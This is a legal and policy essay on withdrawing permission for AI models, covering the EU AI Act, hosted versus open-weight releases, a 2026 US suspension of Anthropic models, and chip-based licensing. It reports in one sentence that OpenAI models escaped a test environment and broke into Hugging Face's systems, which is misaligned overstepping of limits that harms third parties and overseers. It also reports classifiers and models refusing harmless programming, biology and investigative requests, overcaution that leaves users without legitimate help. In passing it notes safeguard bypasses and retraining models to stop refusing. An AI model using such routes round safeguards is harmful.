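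Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to reduce the danger, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

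The Act is stricter about *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must complete a conformity assessment before selling them, but in most cases they do the assessment themselves. National authorities can order an unsafe system off the market. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to start them in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

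This design avoids much of the delay and favouritism that critics fear from licensing, because no official has to approve a model before release. It relies on the company's own tests and on the regulator noticing trouble quickly. The sanction is also weaker than it looks, because a company with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, and a model in a close race might earn more than that. The result is something like Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule with the roles reversed, in which a rich enough developer could pay to keep a dangerous model on sale until the Commission fined it again or national authorities stepped in.

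## Can permission to deploy an AI system be withdrawn once it is in use?

Revoking a licence changes what the holder may lawfully do, but it doesn't switch off the machine. This rarely matters for a nuclear reactor, because it is at a known address and inspectors can see whether it is running. An AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy, so whether a government can withdraw it depends on who has the file.

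### Hosted and open-weight models

A *hosted* model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Customers send requests over the internet but never receive the weights. The developer can switch off the service within hours, or refuse one customer or one type of request. For example, Anthropic runs its Claude Fable 5 model alongside *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous cybersecurity requests. When a classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

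After a developer switches a model off, users still have whatever it has already written for them. The weights also still exist, so the developer has to keep guarding them against theft, much as the owner of a closed reactor has to keep cooling the fuel.

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, and those copies cannot be recalled. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. A month later it led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Until 4 November, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model by shutting down its service. Now it can only remove the files from its pages, which does not stop other people from posting copies elsewhere.

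Private licences do little to stop people using a model once its weights are published. Developers usually publish weights under their own licences, and Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, let Meta terminate them if a user breaks the terms. Termination makes further use unlawful, but the user's copy of the model still works.

Permission to publish weights is therefore permanent in effect, whatever a statute calls it. A regulator should judge the request before release, as if it were for an entitlement. The regulator also has to consider what other people could turn the model into, because classifiers that run beside a hosted model don't come with the weights, and people who have the weights can often train the model to stop refusing requests.

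Moonshot took a more durable precaution by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement on the test. Somebody with enough computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

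A regulator can therefore be right to permit hosted use of a model but not its open release. When a technology is worth allowing only if the state can still stop it, as in the earlier example with a possible loss of 100, the regulator should license the hosted service and bar the developer from publishing the weights.

It could also make developers host a model for several months before publishing it, rather than the twelve days Moonshot waited. A longer wait would probably expose more flaws, since the US government had a report of a weakness in Fable 5 within three days of its launch. But it would reveal less about what people can do by retraining the model, so testers would have to try retraining it themselves.

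### An order that disclaimed licensing

American officials had their first real test of withdrawing a frontier model in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos model was unusually good at hacking and given it only to selected partners. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, directing several agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing such models.

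Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The relevant section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

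That sentence gave developers less protection than it seemed to, because it limited only what that section authorised, and another clause preserved every power that agencies already had under other laws. The order also created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government. In Hohfeld's terms, developers had no new immunity. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, cites a warning from when Trump signed the order that it would actually set up involuntary pre-approval.

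### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The American and British governments helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

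At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

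The letter cited national security but gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. An official told the news site Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the launch, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which relays these remarks, concludes that the government wanted the model off the market for Americans too, and knew that barring foreigners would have that effect.

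Temporarily halting a model so that defenders can catch up makes sense if the model really gives attackers a new advantage. The shutdown partly worked against this aim because it also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find and repair weaknesses.

Anthropic replied that this weakness gave attackers no new advantage. It tested the reported method on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly asked whether the government would now claim a kill switch every time someone found a flaw.

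Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from these findings, but they were specific enough for others to check, and the government published nothing to contradict them. The findings make the length of the shutdown hard to defend, though they don't show that officials were wrong to act on the first evening, when they may not have known what other models could do.

The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

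Outside lawyers did not think the directive was plainly illegal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear. But export controls are a poor fit for hosted models. As Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains, they cover the transfer of a particular item from one party to another, whereas anyone can call on a hosted model at any time. A company exporting a machine tool has to check one buyer, but Anthropic would have had to check the person behind every request, so the ban on foreigners ended up applying to everyone.

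Observers also disagreed about the motive. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the June directive might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but rejected the idea that it was a deliberate attack on Europe. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepted that another administration might have done the same, but saw little reason to give this one the benefit of the doubt. Without published reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government acted for safety or out of a grudge against Anthropic.

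### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI took a different course with its next model, GPT-5.6, which it offered on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release this way. The administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and the model went on general release the next day.

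Nobody formally ordered OpenAI to wait, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The staged release did less damage than the Fable 5 shutdown because the general public only had to wait thirteen days for something it had never had. Bentham would have approved of acting before people had formed expectations. It is better for officials to raise doubts about a hosted model before launch, even though they can switch it off later.

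On 4 August the White House showed companies the framework promised in the June order. It would not publish the document or let attendees photograph it, so they relied largely on memory, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026). An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026) described the framework's contents using accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer would restrict its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used the model.

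The limit on employees is useful because a model can do harm before anyone deploys it. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But participation is voluntary, so the limit doesn't apply to developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out.

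The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had requested records and sued for them. The 132 pages it received in September revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The companies that met with officials had at least some idea of what the officials wanted, but a start-up that wasn't invited could not design its model to meet the standard.

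Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework reportedly disclaims any restriction on them after release. An industry adviser told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that a voluntary American scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Moonshot's. That is true, but it doesn't explain why American open-weight models should escape review. For withdrawal, the exemption is backwards, because officials can correct a mistake about a hosted model later, but their only real chance to stop an open one is in the days before publication. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models.

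### What a formal licence would have supplied

The table compares the two episodes with what a well-designed licence would normally provide.

| Feature of a formal licence | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria set in advance | No public standard for how serious a weakness had to be | No public standard for approval |
| Notice | 90 minutes | Request came before the public launch |
| Reasons | A letter citing national security, without details | Security concerns, known mainly through press reports |
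| Appeal | No clear route short of a lawsuit | Nothing to appeal, since OpenAI had agreed |
| Path to reinstatement | Private talks, ending after 18 days | Private talks, ending after about 12 days |

The short notice is the easiest part to excuse, since emergency suspensions often come before any hearing, and 90 minutes might be too long if attackers were already using the weakness. The lack of criteria did more harm. Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed way to rate such weaknesses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has proposed scoring them on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily someone could learn the method. If the Commerce Department had applied the first point in June by running the same test on other models, it might have settled the matter within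 days. The proposal is a reasonable first draft, though companies shouldn't write the final standard for their own products.

The choice of law made an appeal difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its requirement that federal licence holders get a written warning and a chance to comply. It also removes the usual way to ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. Under the rules for aircraft, an independent board would have ruled within about a week on whether there was a real emergency.

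Under a statute such as the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have known the deadline and what it had to do to get a provisional order lifted. But Fable 5 might not have come back sooner, because the order could have lasted longer than the shutdown did.

In June the conditions for reinstatement seemed to change. An official first said that the models would return once the government had improved its own defences, which Anthropic could not do for it. Lutnick later gave Anthropic's cooperation as the reason for reinstatement. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to its models, as well as dedicated staff and computing power for testing and research. It presented these commitments as voluntary and said some built on earlier work. They may well make its models safer. But a government that can keep a product off the market without stating its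 conditions can ask for almost anything. Investors in power plants worry about the same hold-up problem.

HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work faster than a lawsuit. That is probably good advice for one company, but if it cooperates, no court rules on the limits of the power, and the next company faces the same uncertainty. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* of 3 August 2026, five U.S. senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal. They also asked how it would distinguish an isolated weakness from an unacceptable risk, and how it would treat developers with similar models alike.

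### The cost to users

There is little evidence of how much the shutdown harmed Anthropic's customers. HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada. Legion says its business was significantly affected when its Canadian teams lost access. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of customers' total losses.

Withdrawing Fable 5 probably caused little disruption for most customers, because it had been on sale for only three days. Few companies could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. A model that had been on sale for a year would be a much harder test of whether permission can be withdrawn.

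Some problems continued after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users also complained that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Customers who used the model through other companies' cloud services had to wait a little longer to regain access.

The senators were more worried about customers who might now avoid American models altogether. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched, though it suggests some investors expected them to.

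### Licences built into chips

Some researchers want to enforce permission through hardware. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and data-centre chips to run the largest models at a useful speed. Under a proposal called *offline licensing*, each chip would work only while it had a current licence from a regulator. James Petrie (2024) described a simple version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

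The regulator would keep a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign a small file for each chip. The file would identify the chip and state how much the owner may use it, for example 700 hours. The chip would contain a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. Its *firmware*, the low-level software that controls it, would count down the allowance and then disable the chip until the owner loaded a new file. The owner could load the file from a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

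This licenses the use of a chip, whatever model it runs. To stop one dangerous model, the regulator would have to let the licences lapse on every chip that might run it, which would also stop harmless work on those chips. Building a chip that can distinguish between models would require further inventions.

The regulator can let a licence expire instead of revoking it. The chip stops unless the regulator renews its licence, so nobody has to find the owner or send an order. If licences last 30 days and renewal dates are evenly spread, a chip will run for another 15 days on average after the regulator decides not to renew, and for 30 at most. Daily licences would stop chips much sooner, but a brief failure at the regulator's office could also stop every honest user's chips.

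Automatic expiry would also override the American rule that normally keeps a licence in force while a timely renewal application is pending. A chip would stop on schedule unless the regulator issued a temporary licence. A legislature that wanted to preserve this protection would have to require the regulator to issue one.

Parts of the technology already exist. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) point out in *Secure, Governable Chips* that iPhones use similar mechanisms to block unauthorised software. Petrie thought manufacturers might add licensing to some existing AI chips within a year through a firmware update, but warned that people with physical access and the right equipment could defeat it. Better protection would need tamper-resistant chips. For years, owners could keep using older chips without the mechanism, and smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers. Governments would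 also have to create an office to issue the licences and set rules on when it may refuse them.

A working system would give whoever held the key an off-switch for much of a country's computing. A government could use it against a critic, or against an ally in a trade dispute. Anyone who stole the key could license anybody, and an official who lost it could bring hospitals and banks to a halt. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that such controls would help hackers. The point about security is sound, although Nvidia would also lose sales if customers distrusted its chips.

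Several bodies could share the key. If licences expire automatically, though, requiring fewer signatures protects users against a needless shutdown but makes it easier for the wrong people to get a licence. Suppose there are five bodies and any three can sign a licence. No single body can shut the chips down, but three can do it by refusing to sign. If any two can sign, four would have to refuse, but two corrupt bodies could license a criminal.

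In June, export controls left slightly more room for resistance than chip licences would. A company that thinks an order is unlawful can ask a judge to block it before obeying, though 90 minutes is hardly enough time. With chip licences, the judge would have to order the regulator to sign a new licence file before the old one expired.

### Planning for a model to disappear

A business that relies on a hosted model needs to know where it uses that model. This can be hard to find out, because the model may be inside another supplier's software, and some software switches automatically to the newest version. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends listing every such connection, redirecting those that lead to a suspended model, and recording when access ended and what replaced it. It also warns that a substitute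 may need its own checks. A bank that has tested one model for reading loan applications can't assume that another will treat applicants the same way, so it should test the fallback model before it needs it.

The fallback must also be likely to remain available if the main model is withdrawn. Another model from the same developer is convenient, but an order against the whole company would remove both. A rival's model may share the same weakness, as Anthropic's tests suggested, and a consistent regulator would then suspend it too. An older, less capable model is often the safest choice if it can do the essential work.

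An open-weight model on the company's own computers is the most secure fallback, since nobody can switch it off remotely. According to the senators, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused too many of the necessary requests. Abrupt suspensions give other companies a reason to keep open-weight models ready, and each company that does so makes the regulator's power over hosted models a little less useful.

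How much notice users get before a model is withdrawn should depend on the reason for withdrawing it. If regulators find that a model gives unreliable medical advice, they could warn patients and doctors at once but give clinics a few weeks to switch to something else. If criminals are using the model to attack power stations, advance notice would only encourage them to attack sooner. Even then, the developer could block the dangerous function immediately and keep the rest running for another month.

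That kind of partial restriction needs preparation. The June directive was written as a partial restriction, but it became total because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality. This would make a similar order easier to follow, but would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Restricting particular organisations or types of request, both of which Anthropic had managed by 1 July, seems better because it requires less information about individuals and targets the danger more directly.

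A regulator could require these arrangements before it licensed a hosted model, just as nuclear regulators, before a plant opens, require money for dismantling it. The developer would have to show that it could restrict the model by customer and by task, and that it kept an older model ready to take over. Computing capacity should not be a great obstacle, because the machines that ran the suspended model could run the older one. The regulator could test the arrangements by having the developer switch a small share of its customers to the older model for an hour.

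AI agents need extra care, because they may be partway through a long task when the model stops. An agent that is moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave them split between the old system and the new one. Its operator should save its progress regularly and have a way to finish or undo the work without the agent. If the danger allows, the regulator could forbid new tasks at once and give people a few hours to complete existing ones under supervision.
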